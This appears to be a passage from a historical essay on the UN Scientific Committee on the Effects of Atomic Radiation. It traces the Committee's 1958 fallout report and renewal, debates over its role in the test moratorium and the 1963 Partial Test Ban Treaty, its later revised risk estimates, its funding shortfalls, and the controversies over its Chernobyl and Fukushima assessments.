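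Rolf Sievert of Sweden praised the harmony among the scientists and explained why better data would take time. People had been using radiation increasingly, mostly in medicine, for about two decades before anyone could show that it might have serious long-term effects. Small doses were even harder to study because their effects were delayed and cumulative. Animal experiments and statistics on human disease both had limits, and no country could use the statistics effectively on its own. He asked for closer co-operation among the organisations concerned, partly because scientists and officials might otherwise misinterpret one another's data.

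### Reconstructing 3,750,000 cases

Zorin used the report's numbers more aggressively than any other speaker that day, but he did not explain how he reached 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage "within a single generation". The yearly ranges in Lodge's cable cover the same three kinds of harm, so they are the most obvious possible source. Multiplying them by thirty years gives these totals.

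| Harm from continued testing | Lower limit over 30 years | Upper limit over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 60,000 | 900,000 |
| Bone tumours | 180,000 | 5,100,000 |
| Major genetic defects | 30,000 | 3,600,000 |
| **Total** | **270,000** | **9,600,000** |

Zorin's figure is about fourteen times the lower total and two-fifths of the upper one, below the midpoint of 4.9 million. It equals 125,000 a year over a thirty-year generation, or 150,000 a year over a twenty-five-year one. He may have started from a round yearly estimate like these, or from figures that the Committee revised after May. The ranges give no particular reason to choose either yearly number, so this reconstruction shows only that his total was possible on the Committee's most unfavourable assumptions.

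Zorin's phrase "within a single generation" is hard to defend. On these assumptions, a generation of tests might eventually cause 3,750,000 cases, but the harm is so delayed that many of them would appear after that generation had passed. Zorin gave a number of victims, as critics of testing had in 1955, whereas Macmillan had compared fallout with other sources of radiation, as the AEC did.

Lodge had been right about the value of the UN name. In November 1957, Czechoslovakia's delegate gave the First Committee casualty estimates from British scientists and Pauling, according to UN General Assembly records. A year later, Zorin could attribute a figure of 3,750,000 cases to a UN committee whose American and British members had approved its report.

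### Renewed but not widened

Despite these differences, every speaker on 5 December wanted the Committee to continue. According to the UN General Assembly's account of the proceedings, twelve Committee members, including the United States, Britain, France, India and the United Arab Republic, had already submitted a resolution to continue it. The other three members, Brazil, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, had not joined them, but Zorin promised Soviet support.

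The governments had different reasons for supporting the Committee. The United States could claim credit for an institution it had proposed, whose dose estimates agreed with those of its own Academy. The Soviet Union had gained an official statement that ending the contamination would benefit health. India and South Africa saw a need for the Committee as long as tests continued, and Sweden wanted it to review new findings, including the unusually heavy fallout it had recently measured at home. The uncertainty that Barco emphasised also helped, because a government could hope that later research would revise the 1958 estimates, whether it wanted them lowered or feared they were too low.

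The sponsors also avoided subjects that governments disagreed on. Their resolution did not mention nuclear tests, and Lall said there was no need to restate the terms of reference, which the 1955 resolution had defined. Reopening them might have revived the arguments over weapons and over data from mainland China.

Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had suggested a wider role for the Committee, with more research projects, conferences, technical experts and equipment, and possibly an international monitoring service or laboratory. South Africa's delegate objected that much of this would duplicate the work of the IAEA, whose 1959 budget already covered safety studies, conferences, equipment and experts. He wanted the two secretariats to spend a year discussing how to divide the work. France made a similar argument about the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organisation,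 and proposed keeping the Committee's budget at its 1958 level. Zorin thought operational work would distract the scientists. Barco was less categorical and said the Committee should set its own priorities and consult the other agencies, especially the IAEA.

The worry about duplication was reasonable for X-rays, reactors and safety at work. It was weaker for fallout because the military uses of atomic energy were outside the IAEA's remit, as South Africa's delegate acknowledged. A UN service that monitored fallout would mainly have overlapped with national networks. No delegate that day objected to giving other countries independent measurements, but the testing powers had an interest in leaving the work to national laboratories.

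The Soviet Union had wanted a wider mandate for the Committee in 1955, but in 1958 Zorin called the original terms of reference "fully adequate". By then the Soviet Union could pursue a test ban directly in Geneva and use the Committee's findings to support its case without a wider mandate.

India sponsored the resolution, which the First Committee approved unanimously on 8 December and the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote five days later. The Assembly urged "all concerned" to take note of the report's suggestions and views, and told UNSCEAR to avoid duplicating other agencies' work. It set no new deadline and asked UNSCEAR to report "as appropriate", although India had persuaded the sponsors of the 1955 resolution to delete similar wording.

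## Did the assessment calm the dispute or strengthen the case against testing?

The General Assembly renewed UNSCEAR in December 1958, six weeks after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun an informal moratorium on nuclear tests, which lasted until 1961. In 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Historians and UN officials disagree about how much the Committee had to do with the moratorium or the treaty.

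Some of the disagreement comes from confusing what the sponsors wanted from the Committee with how the public argument over fallout developed and why governments changed their policies. A committee that a government sets up to calm people can alarm them instead, and public alarm does not always change policy.

### Four views of the Committee

The historian Soraya Boudia treats the Committee as part of an international system of expertise on radiation that developed in the 1950s. In Boudia's view, political leaders used such bodies mainly to rebuild public trust. Activists wanted an end to testing, and a scientific inquiry let governments offer a milder response and postpone a decision on whether to stop. Boudia argues that protest movements also helped create the system, as did scientists who had research to pursue and professional standing to gain.

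Néstor Herran's *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (2013) focuses on the diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques that governments used inside the Committee to control its scientific debate and public image. Surveillance matters in this account because the networks that measured fallout had begun as military ones. A filter that catches strontium also catches evidence of what another country has exploded, so a testing power had reasons unrelated to health for controlling the measurements. Herran also thinks that the scientists, by working together, formed an international network that aspired to objectivity and political independence.

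Higuchi agrees that the United States and Britain wanted a reassuring result, but argues that they lost control of the inquiry once appointed experts could scrutinise their safety claims. Besides the challenge from Japanese and Soviet scientists, intellectuals in many countries asked what right anyone had to harm innocent bystanders. Higuchi concludes that the changed understanding of fallout influenced the decisions that led to the moratorium. As expert opinion became more cautious, the Eisenhower administration found it harder to defend a policy that included atmospheric tests.

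The official accounts are simpler. The IAEA wrote in an anniversary article, *UNSCEAR*, that the Committee's 1958 and 1962 reports "laid the scientific grounds" on which governments negotiated and signed the 1963 treaty. According to the agency, Werner Burkart, one of its deputy directors general, made much the same claim at the Committee's fiftieth anniversary celebration in May 2006. In a message to the same event, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called the reports "impartial, dispassionate and scientific" and credited them with significant worldwide reductions in radiation exposure. Lindee and colleagues consider Annan's sentence hyperbole, though they attribute it to the former IAEA head Hans Blix.

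These views conflict less than they appear to. Boudia and Herran mostly explain why governments built the Committee as they did and how they tried to manage it, while Higuchi and the UN officials make claims about its effects. Boudia could therefore be right about the governments' motives in 1955 and Higuchi about the result in 1963.

### What the sponsors achieved

The documents support much of what Boudia and Herran say about intentions. The American and British governments worked to keep weapons out of the mandate, and American diplomats tried to keep the first session out of the news.

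Herran's emphasis on surveillance also helps explain why both superpowers resisted a UN monitoring network in 1958, when they agreed on little else about testing. UN stations would have given many other countries the kind of information the nuclear powers had been gathering for military intelligence since before 1953.

The evidence for deliberate delay is weaker. For two and a half years, governments could answer critics by pointing to the Committee's inquiry, and all three nuclear powers went on testing. But they hardly needed that excuse to continue. The American Joint Chiefs had rejected a moratorium in April 1954, almost a year before the Federation of American Scientists proposed a UN commission. In September 1957, with the report still unfinished, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the General Assembly that suspending tests would not in itself do anything to stop the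 arms race, and that the West would not weaken its nuclear deterrent without matching progress on conventional forces. Bulgaria's delegate later quoted the speech against Britain, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962).

To show that the Committee delayed a ban, a historian would need to find a government that was ready to stop testing but waited for the scientists. The Committee was also a poor means of delay because the Assembly had set a deadline of July 1958, so governments that used the inquiry as an excuse to wait knew when that excuse would end.

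Governments had more control over the Committee's procedure than over its conclusions. If the sponsors wanted the Committee to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban, they had failed by May 1958, when Lodge warned that the report would increase the pressure on Washington.

Paragraph 54 allowed for necessary X-rays but not for necessary bomb tests. Higuchi argues that the fallout dispute as a whole reinforced this distinction, so that people came to regard military contamination as unacceptable and civilian radiation as a reasonable risk. Boudia's argument about trust therefore fits nuclear power and medicine better than it fits bomb tests.

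### The argument moves to local milk

Higuchi finds that public distrust grew during the moratorium, even though the three powers were adding no new fallout to the stratosphere, which suggests that the 1958 report had not calmed the public. Scientists and other residents in parts of the United States and Britain resented the government's control of information about fallout and began checking local food and drink themselves. Some of the places with heavy fallout, including Minnesota and Wales, already had strong traditions of political dissent. The surveys found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances lacked a sufficient scientific basis.

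In the United States, the biologist Barry Commoner helped start the Committee for Nuclear Information, which published material on strontium-90 and the diseases it might cause. Reports of contaminated milk led to surveys across the country. Parents could follow this evidence without understanding dose commitment or having an opinion about thresholds.

The local surveys revealed local differences in exposure that the UN Committee's average dose for the world's population could not show. A few heavily contaminated valleys barely change an average over 3 billion people, though the contamination matters a great deal to the families who live there. The Committee had shown that diet and latitude could change the dose several times over, which gave people reason to doubt any single national figure. But Higuchi traces the surveys to resentment of the government, which people could have felt without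 reading a UN report.

American officials continued to compare fallout with natural radiation. In 1963 the government's radiation advisers expected substantially more fallout than the year before, but not enough to justify countermeasures. They estimated that all past tests would give Americans 110 millirems over 30 years, about a thirtieth of the dose from natural sources. The experts working with UNSCEAR had estimated at most 18 millirems if tests stopped in 1958. But that was a world average for the reproductive organs, and fallout was heavier over the United States. The tests of 1961 and 1962 probably explain much of the difference.

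A government could keep reassuring people without disputing UNSCEAR's science by comparing fallout with natural radiation. But according to Higuchi, the refusal to take countermeasures deepened public distrust, and campaigners in the early 1960s centred their case on children and contaminated milk.

### Why the tests stopped in 1958

The main events between 1958 and 1963 came in this order.

| Date | Event |
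|---|---|
| 8–10 April 1958 | President Eisenhower's science advisers favour an agreed halt to tests |
| July–August 1958 | Experts from East and West meet in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests |
| 10 August 1958 | The UN releases UNSCEAR's first full report |
| 22 August 1958 | Eisenhower offers to suspend tests for a year and negotiate |
| 31 October 1958 | Talks open in Geneva and the moratorium begins |
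| 1959 | The United States turns towards a ban on atmospheric tests only |
| 31 August 1961 | The Soviet Union announces that it will resume testing |
| September 1962 | UNSCEAR's second full report comes out |
| 5 August 1963 | The three powers sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty |

Eisenhower made his offer twelve days after the report, but American policy had begun to change months earlier. In January 1958 the president ordered a study of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if tests stopped, and of whether anyone could monitor a halt. A group under the physicist Hans Bethe, with members from the AEC, the Defense Department and the CIA, finished the study on 28 March and made no recommendation.

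After discussing the study for three days, the president's Science Advisory Committee concluded that an agreed halt to testing would leave the United States technically ahead for at least several years, and that the country could not keep its lead in any other way. It wanted an agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack, the American test series of 1958. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs had drawn the opposite conclusion from the American lead. The committee's argument was about military advantage and did not depend on how many people fallout would kill.

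A diplomatic exchange that began in late April led to the Geneva meeting of experts. They studied whether instruments could detect violations of a test ban, and they recommended a system of international control posts and inspections. When the UN published the report on 10 August, some US advisers already favoured a halt on strategic grounds, and the experts in Geneva were working out how to police one. Eisenhower made his offer just after the experts adopted their conclusions.

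These dates rule out the simplest version of the official account, in which scientists reported the danger and governments then stopped. They count less against Higuchi's argument, which concerns a change in the understanding of fallout over several years. UNSCEAR's members had been reading each other's evidence since 1956, and the two national reports had appeared in June of that year. Public pressure was also building before August 1958, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles acknowledged how badly the tests were affecting opinion. When the strategic argument for a halt appeared in April, the administration was already looking for a way to answer its critics.

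The report may have affected the timing of the administration's announcement, since the State Department's August memorandum listed its release as one reason to settle the question of tests. But the memorandum also listed the approaching General Assembly, so the administration might well have announced something that month even without the report.

### The turn to a partial ban

The experts in Geneva had agreed on a control system, but the agreement did not last. On 5 January 1959, American negotiators presented new data on underground explosions and asked for much more inspection. They argued that distant instruments could not reliably tell a buried explosion from an earthquake. According to the United Nations record, Bulgaria's delegate later told the First Committee that the Western powers knew such inspection would amount to espionage and that the Soviet Union could not accept it. The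 dispute made a ban on all tests much harder to reach.

A ban on atmospheric tests required no inspections on anyone's territory, because other countries could detect those tests from outside. It also removed the fallout, since a bomb buried deeply enough leaves nearly all its radioactive material in the surrounding rock. In 1959 the Eisenhower administration decided it could do without atmospheric tests and began to seek an agreement that banned them and left underground testing for later.

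Higuchi attributes this turn to the combination of the local surveys, which had destroyed public trust in the safety of tests, and underground testing, which American opponents of arms control had developed as a way to contain fallout without giving up tests altogether. Supporters of testing had tried a technical answer before, in the mid-1950s, when they borrowed the language of pollution control and promised a "clean bomb" that would produce little fallout. Dulles told the General Assembly in 1957 that the United States was working to eliminate the radioactivity of thermonuclear explosions.

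A government could accept all of paragraph 54 and still test nuclear weapons underground. This weakened the scientists' report as an argument for stopping the arms race but made it easier for a nuclear power to accept.

The Committee's influence is also difficult to isolate because the tests that spread strontium over the world were the ones other countries could detect, since explosions in the open release radioactive debris. A government concerned only about strontium in children's bones would therefore have banned the same tests as one concerned only about cheating. The superpowers' later decision to allow only underground tests is consistent with either concern.

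Giving up atmospheric tests was also becoming less of a strategic sacrifice. As the United States learned more about underground testing, it found that it could develop much of what it wanted without testing in the atmosphere. In August 1962, its representative at the disarmament talks listed the military benefits of small underground explosions, including work on new kinds of weapons. That October, Ceylon's delegate pointed out that a partial ban would benefit only the countries that could afford to test underground.

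### Moscow resumes and the Committee reports again

On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and that autumn it exploded many large bombs in the atmosphere. On 27 October the General Assembly appealed to it not to set off a 50-megaton bomb before the end of the month, but the Soviet Union exploded the bomb three days later. The appeal appears alongside the United Nations' *Continuation of suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests* (1961), a resolution on the moratorium that cited the "grave and continuing hazards" of radiation from test explosions.

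Soviet scientists had helped to establish that fallout was dangerous, and Soviet delegates had used UNSCEAR's findings more forcefully than anyone else in 1958, but this did not stop their government from testing. Its position on a test ban changed with its military plans. In September 1956 the Soviet premier wrote to Eisenhower that governments could settle the question of tests at once, separately from general disarmament. In November 1961, according to the United Nations, the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin said that they could not do so at present. A year later the Soviet Union was again offering a separate agreement. By the time of the treaty, Soviet tests accounted for about 70 percent of the energy released by all announced atmospheric tests.

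The American response was a little more restrained. President John F. Kennedy kept American tests underground for nearly eight months after the Soviet announcement, then allowed atmospheric tests from 25 April 1962. In a speech that March, he said he regretted the need for them, but that a country that did not test could not keep up with one that did. Higuchi argues that concern about fallout still influenced policy in this period, even though both superpowers seemed to have put it aside, because some leaders and scientific advisers found the contamination morally objectionable. Kennedy's delay is consistent with that, though his government had practical reasons to test underground first, since the sites were ready.

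UNSCEAR published its second full report in September 1962, during this new round of tests. It was 442 pages long, nearly twice the length of the first, according to its catalogue entry. *The Effects of Ionising Radiations on Human Populations*, a summary of the report, shows that the Committee again reviewed genetic and somatic effects and the doses from nature, medicine and work, and ended by comparing doses and estimating risks.

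Much of what the Committee added concerned how fallout from an explosion reached people, where the 1958 calculation had used assumptions. The Committee traced how debris formed, travelled and came down. It examined contamination in people's diets, the dose to their tissues, strontium-90 in human bone, and caesium-137 in both food and people. It also covered radioactive waste and separately examined short-lived isotopes and carbon-14, which the 1958 experts had left out of their table of victims.

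The Committee's conclusion on testing was also firmer in 1962. In 1958 it had said that an end to contamination would benefit human health. Now it said that a final end to nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations, because nobody had an effective way to prevent the harm from worldwide fallout. This was closer to what the Soviet Union had wanted in 1958, although the Soviet Union was itself testing when the Committee said it.

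The second report came too late to have prompted the idea of a partial ban. The United States had been considering one since 1959, and by early September 1962 delegates in Geneva were already discussing Western and Soviet versions. At most, the report gave governments that supported a ban fresh evidence for the Assembly's debate that October.

### Fallout or the arms race

Seven speeches in the First Committee in October 1962 show what had changed since 1955. The delegates of Burma, Bulgaria and Ceylon spoke on 16 October, and those of Malaya, Sweden, Hungary and Greece on 19 October. None defended fallout as harmless, but they disagreed about whether ending it was enough.

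Greece's delegate, Dimitri Bitsios, preferred a ban on all tests but would accept a ban on only those that produced fallout, since this would remove "the most serious and immediate danger". Malaya's delegate also thought a partial ban deserved serious consideration if governments could not agree on underground tests. Hungary's delegate objected that governments willing to accept a partial ban were "considering only the radiation danger" when the greater danger was nuclear war. These exchanges appear in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1252nd Meeting* (1962).

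Ceylon's delegate, G. P. Malalasekera, had made a similar objection three days earlier. He called fallout a by-product of the tests and said that eliminating it could never be the main objective, because governments could go on searching for a supreme weapon underground. Burma's delegate saw the attraction of ending radioactive pollution but doubted that a partial ban would last. He said that a country that could not afford underground tests would not sit idle while its rival carried them out.

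In 1955 delegates to the same committee had argued over whether tests threatened health at all. By 1962 they were arguing about verification and the arms race. UNSCEAR may well have helped cause this change, since it had given governments on both sides a common account of the hazard. But UNSCEAR does not appear in the records of the seven speeches, although its latest report had come out only a month earlier. Malaya's delegate said only that the dangers of testing "had been pointed out year after year".

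Governments had no such common account of underground explosions. Malalasekera complained that countries like Ceylon lacked the knowledge to judge the scientific side of the nuclear problem, and that the powers with that knowledge withheld some of the data. The West said instruments could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, while the Soviet Union said they could. The experts of 1958 had agreed on an answer, but the American government revised its view within five months. Bulgaria's delegate concluded that expert discussions were useful only after governments had made the political decision.

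The Assembly's votes reflected this dispute. On 6 November 1962 it asked for all tests to stop by 1 January 1963. If governments could not agree on a full treaty by then, it wanted them to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and to suspend underground tests temporarily, with an international scientific commission to help detect violations. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the session records that the whole resolution passed by 75 votes to none, with 21 abstentions. But the United States and Britain were among ten countries that voted against the paragraph setting the January deadline, and the ten members of the Soviet bloc voted against the fallback. A second resolution, in which the United States and Britain called for a treaty with international verification, passed by 51 votes to 10, with 40 abstentions.

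Nine months later the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the three environments where detection was easy. It settled neither dispute. The Soviet Union had dropped its demand that underground tests stop in the meantime, and the West had put off its demand for inspection. The Cuban missile crisis had changed relations between the superpowers. It broke out in the middle of the Assembly's debate and gave both governments a reason to seek some agreement. The science of fallout had not changed enough in those months to account for the treaty. By then Soviet scientists had also developed underground testing. Higuchi describes them as torn between national security and the danger of fallout, and underground tests offered them a way to address both.

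### Traces of the Committee in the treaty

The official claim that UNSCEAR laid the scientific grounds for the treaty is most plausible if it means that the Committee gave governments an agreed reason for wanting the contamination to end. It is largely wrong if it means that diplomats used the Committee's reports to work out the terms, because they spent years negotiating over control posts, seismic signals and the number of inspections, about which UNSCEAR had no evidence.

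The treaty contains some support for the second reading. In the preamble, the three governments said they wished "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment" by radioactive substances, a phrase that resembles the Committee's 1958 reference to "the cessation of contamination of the environment". The treaty also forbids an underground test if it sends radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. A government that wanted only to slow the arms race would have had little reason to care where the debris went, although debris abroad is also good evidence of a test. Higuchi argues that the treaty began as an arms control measure and became a means of controlling pollution as well.

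That resemblance does not prove that the negotiators had read the report, since newspapers, scientists and the Assembly had all been writing about contamination for years. A draft or memorandum tracing the preamble to paragraph 54 would be much stronger evidence.

Lindee and colleagues write that the treaty drove testing mostly underground without ending it. The public then paid less attention, and according to Higuchi the change hid the arms race's continuing harm to health and the environment. He also thinks the dispute over worldwide risk failed to draw attention to the people the tests had harmed directly. UNSCEAR's approach had the same limitation, because the people of Rongelap barely affected a calculation that multiplied an average dose by the world's population.

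### Evidence that the Committee made a difference

The most direct evidence that the report strengthened the case against testing would be papers in which officials gave the Committee's findings as a reason to stop. The American record comes close. Lodge's cables and the August 1958 memorandum show that diplomats took the report seriously as a source of political pressure, but not that it persuaded anyone of a danger the National Academy had not already described. The Puerto Rico advisers, who did favour a halt, gave a strategic reason.

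There is more evidence of a second kind, from countries that used the report in place of a large research programme of their own. India argued from the report in December 1958, and Labour members did so in the House of Commons. AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states, printed extracts from it as the first appendix to a study of nuclear testing, which also included draft articles from Ceylon's delegation. These governments could not have stopped the tests themselves, but they could make testing more embarrassing.

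In October 1961 the Assembly also declared that international law made states responsible for actions that might harm the "existing and future generations" of other countries by increasing fallout. A later United Nations resolution repeated the declaration. The Committee had written in 1958 of hazards to "present and future populations" who could not control them. The legal claim depends on something like that finding, because if fallout were harmless below a threshold, no one could say that a distant test had injured another country's people.

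Without UNSCEAR, critics of testing would still have had Pauling, Sakharov, the contaminated rice and milk, and the American and British reports, but not a document that American, British and Soviet scientists had all approved. The two national reports had differed about tenfold over how much strontium people could safely carry, and governments could have kept quoting whichever suited them. This is a good reason to think the Committee strengthened the case against testing, but no other country or period offers a fair comparison to check this against.

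France is the closest available test of whether accepting the Committee's science kept a government from testing. Its scientists joined in the unanimous adoption of the 1958 report and voted for India's sentence calling tests the main source of rising contamination. France exploded its first bomb above the Sahara in February 1960, did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974. Accepting the science did not stop France from testing, because it wanted a bomb and had no other way to develop one.

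Higuchi finds stronger evidence of a lasting change in what later nuclear states did. International pressure grew on France and China to stop their atmospheric tests, and no newly declared nuclear state since then has carried one out. India, which had opposed the tests more persistently than almost any other member of the Committee, set off its first nuclear explosion underground in 1974.

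## Has the Committee's authority lasted?

UNSCEAR has lasted longer than the dispute that led to its creation. The Committee later estimated that the average annual dose from fallout peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had dropped to about 0.005 by the 2000s. (One millisievert equals 100 millirems, the unit scientists used in 1958.) Its reports of the mid-1960s still concentrated on fallout, but people continued to receive radiation from X-rays, reactors and the ground. In 1973 the General Assembly asked the Committee to consider the risks from all sources.

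### Thirty-one members and a small office

The Assembly also let in more countries. It added five members in 1973, invited China in 1986, and raised the total to 27 in 2011 and 31 in 2021, according to UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation* (2024). China's invitation came three decades after the argument over leaving it out. Belarus and Ukraine, which received much of the fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, waited 25 years for seats, and the Marshall Islands still has no seat. Seven members now have nuclear weapons, compared with three in 1955.

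A small secretariat in Vienna, attached to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), organises the work. The delegations meet for about a week each year, and the sessions are still closed, as UNSCEAR (2025) announced for June 2025. The UN Information Service (2024) counted around 180 scientists from 30 member states and ten international organisations at the 2024 session. Between sessions, groups of specialists draft the reports. For the 2024 assessment of public exposure, 57 experts from 20 countries reviewed the scientific literature and data from 61 governments. Governments send their data voluntarily, as they did in the 1950s, and the Committee called its assessment "critically dependent" on these data. The data did not allow a full analysis of the uncertainties.

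The Committee cannot limit anyone's exposure, and it treats radiation protection as outside its mandate. The ICRP uses the Committee's findings to recommend dose limits, the IAEA and other agencies write international standards, and governments turn these into law. This process continues. Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), lists UNSCEAR among the bodies that recently briefed the IAEA's safety standards commission.

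### The 1958 estimates against later ones

UNSCEAR now puts the average natural dose at 3.0 millisieverts a year, three times the figure its experts used in 1958. Natural radiation has not increased. The 1958 experts were estimating the dose to the reproductive organs and bone marrow, while the current figure includes radon, a gas that seeps out of rock and mainly irradiates the lungs. Radon, its decay products and a related gas account for 1.8 of the 3.0 millisieverts. Without them, the current figure is 1.2, close to the old one.

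Until 2024 the Committee estimated the average natural dose at 2.4 millisieverts a year. It attributes the increase to better methods and wider data. Its radon estimates now cover more than 60 percent of the world's population, up from less than 40. That wider coverage came more than sixty years after India's delegate complained, in 1958, that a few countries supplied most of the measurements. The revision also changes every comparison between fallout and natural radiation, because the same fallout dose is now a fifth smaller as a fraction of the natural dose.

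The estimates of harm have changed more than the estimates of dose. The 1958 figures below come from the experts' paper and the Committee's report of that year, and the later figures come from its reports of 1993, 2000 and 2001.

| Estimate | 1958 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemias if a million people each receive 0.1 sievert | 225 cases | About 500 deaths |
| Other cancers from the same dose | Not calculated | About 4,500 to 13,000 deaths |
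| Dose that doubles the natural mutation rate | 0.1 to 1 sievert | About 1 sievert |
| Carbon-14's share of the total dose from tests | 60 to 75 percent | About 86 percent |

The experts of 1958 were right about leukaemia to within a factor of about two, but they left out most of the cancers. In its 2000 report the Committee estimated that one sievert received all at once would eventually kill 9 percent of men and 13 percent of women through solid cancers, meaning tumours in organs such as the lung, breast or stomach. It thought the risk might be half as large if people received the dose slowly, and the table assumes that risk is proportional to dose down to a tenth of a sievert. Leukaemia appeared among the bomb survivors within a few years, but most of the solid cancers took decades, so the experts could hardly have known this in 1958, only thirteen years after the bombings.

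The early estimates of hereditary harm were too high. The highest, 45,600 serious genetic defects from a year of testing, assumed a doubling dose of 0.1 sievert. With the later value of 1 sievert, the same method gives 1,140 to 4,560, though that value rests largely on experiments with mice.

Several other judgements held. Even in its peak year, fallout added less than 5 percent to the average natural dose, and medicine now gives people far more radiation than fallout does. Carbon-14, which the experts had counted separately, turned out to supply most of the total dose from fallout. Strontium-90, the most feared isotope of the 1950s, contributes less than caesium-137 to the dose averaged over the whole body.

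### The Committee stops multiplying

The Committee later turned against the method its experts had used in 1958 to calculate the number of victims. In *UNSCEAR Back on the Job*, its Polish representative, Jaworowski (2003), reported growing reservations among the members about dose commitment and about collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses. Jaworowski opposed the linear no-threshold assumption and welcomed the change. In 2012 the Committee officially advised against the kind of calculation made in 1958, which estimates cases of disease by multiplying very low added doses, no larger than the natural dose, by large numbers of people.

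Chernobyl showed how much depends on this decision. In 1988 UNSCEAR estimated the accident's collective dose at about 600,000 person-sieverts. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, two British radiation specialists writing for Green members of the European Parliament in 2006, multiplied that dose by a risk of 5 to 10 percent per sievert and estimated 30,000 to 60,000 cancer deaths.

In the Chernobyl assessment it published in 2011, UNSCEAR declined to predict deaths among people who had received low doses, because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. It did count 28 deaths from acute radiation sickness in 1986 and more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or adolescents, 15 of which had been fatal by 2005.

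That is scientifically defensible. A forecast of 30,000 deaths looks like a measurement once a newspaper prints it, as the figure of 3,750,000 cases did in the General Assembly. But a short list of confirmed deaths is just as easy to misread, because readers may assume that deaths nobody can count never happened. In 1958 the Committee dealt with the problem by publishing a wide range and warning that it might be too high or too low.

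The American historian Kate Brown made a different objection in *Manual for Survival* (2019). In Ukrainian and Belarusian archives, Brown found Soviet health records in which local doctors reported a broad rise in illness among people living on contaminated land. Brown argues that UN bodies dismissed these reports too readily because they relied on studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where people had received one burst of radiation from outside the body, while villagers near Chernobyl ate contaminated food for years. Brown also argues that the nuclear powers had a motive to play down the damage, since a finding that low doses caused widespread illness would have exposed them to claims from people near their own test sites.

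The usual reply is that clinic records cannot separate the effects of radiation from those of everything else that happened. Doctors in the contaminated districts examined people far more closely after the accident, and the collapse of the Soviet economy then affected diet, drinking and medical care. Jim Smith, a British environmental scientist, also accused Brown of leaving out a large body of published research. UNSCEAR looks for illness that rises with dose, and it found little apart from effects in the emergency workers and the thyroid cancers. This is stronger evidence about what radiation caused than the clinic records are, but it does not answer Brown's complaint that nobody set up a study of the villagers on the scale of the one in Japan. Without such a study, a moderate increase in common diseases would be very hard to find.

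### A budget of $26,000 for consultants

Jaworowski thought that the Committee had suffered for its views on Chernobyl. Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002) describes how the Committee nearly stopped working that year. UNSCEAR relies on outside consultants to review the literature and draft its reports. About 1992 it had $180,000 for their travel and fees. This fell to $52,000 in the two-year budget for 2000–01, and the UN then halved it for 2002–03, leaving about $26,000. The whole budget for 2002–03 was $674,000, roughly half of what it had been a decade earlier. The Committee cancelled its 2002 session. Its scientific secretary, Norman Gentner, said that the consultants already got "a pittance" and that it had become impossible to function.

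Gentner blamed general cost-cutting at the UN and the bad luck that the secretariat had no head when officials negotiated the budget. Members were also unhappy with UNEP, which passes on the Committee's money, and one view was that "a divorce would help". Jaworowski suspected that the Committee had been punished because, by his account, it had dared to state in 2000 that Chernobyl had done practically no observable harm to the population.

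Most of the fall in the consultancy budget came before the 2000 report was published, so the report can explain only the last cut. Neglect seems a better explanation than revenge, although it can do the same damage. His summary of the report was also too optimistic, because in it the Committee described about 1,800 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children.

The Committee's funding returned quickly once people complained. Brazil, whose scientist Joyce Lipsztein chaired the Committee, planned to raise the matter in the Assembly, and scientific journals covered it. At the end of 2002 the Assembly urged UNEP to strengthen the funding, and the Committee met again in January 2003 with ten draft documents to review. Jaworowski expected the one on Chernobyl to appear in 2006, but it did not appear until 2011.

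The Committee is short of money again. The Assembly had approved a larger budget for 2024 and two new posts, but the UN was running out of cash and that year released only 60 percent of the budget for non-staff costs. Sixteen member states paid their own scientists' fares to Vienna, as the American and British delegates in 1955 had wanted governments to do. Three evaluations due to start between 2020 and 2024 had not begun, including one on the eye and one on the immune system. Six governments gave extra money to a trust fund, but UNSCEAR called such funding neither predictable nor sustainable. Depending on gifts from the governments it serves would also weaken the Committee's claim to independence.

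The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) shows that in October the UN had still not filled all the secretariat's posts and was considering new arrangements for the secretariat under UN80, its current reform programme. In December the UN General Assembly again stressed the need for sufficient and predictable funding, much as it has since 2002.

### Fukushima, and who chooses the scientists

UNSCEAR faced a similar argument after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011. Before UNSCEAR had finished its assessment, its chair told delegates that preliminary findings indicated no health effects, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Resolution Endorsing Scientific Committee's Intention to Conclude Assessment*. This reassurance came early, since the thyroid cancers after Chernobyl had taken about four years to appear. In its full reports, the Committee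 found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute to radiation.

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaigning federation of doctors, objected that the Committee had relied on data from the Japanese authorities and the plant's operator, and that it had underestimated the release. In 2015 the epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues reported that children in parts of Fukushima prefecture had thyroid cancer at up to 50 times the national rate.

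Both sides accept that doctors found many cancers but disagree about why. Japan had given ultrasound scans to some 300,000 children, most of whom had no symptoms. Any such survey will look alarming when compared with a national rate based on patients who went to a doctor. The Committee pointed to surveys in three distant prefectures, where scans found small thyroid abnormalities about as often. It also noted that thyroid doses had been much lower than around Chernobyl. Tsuda replied that many of the tumours had already spread to the lymph nodes, which made them harder to dismiss as harmless growths found by scanning. The low doses and the comparison surveys favour the Committee's reading, though those surveys were small.

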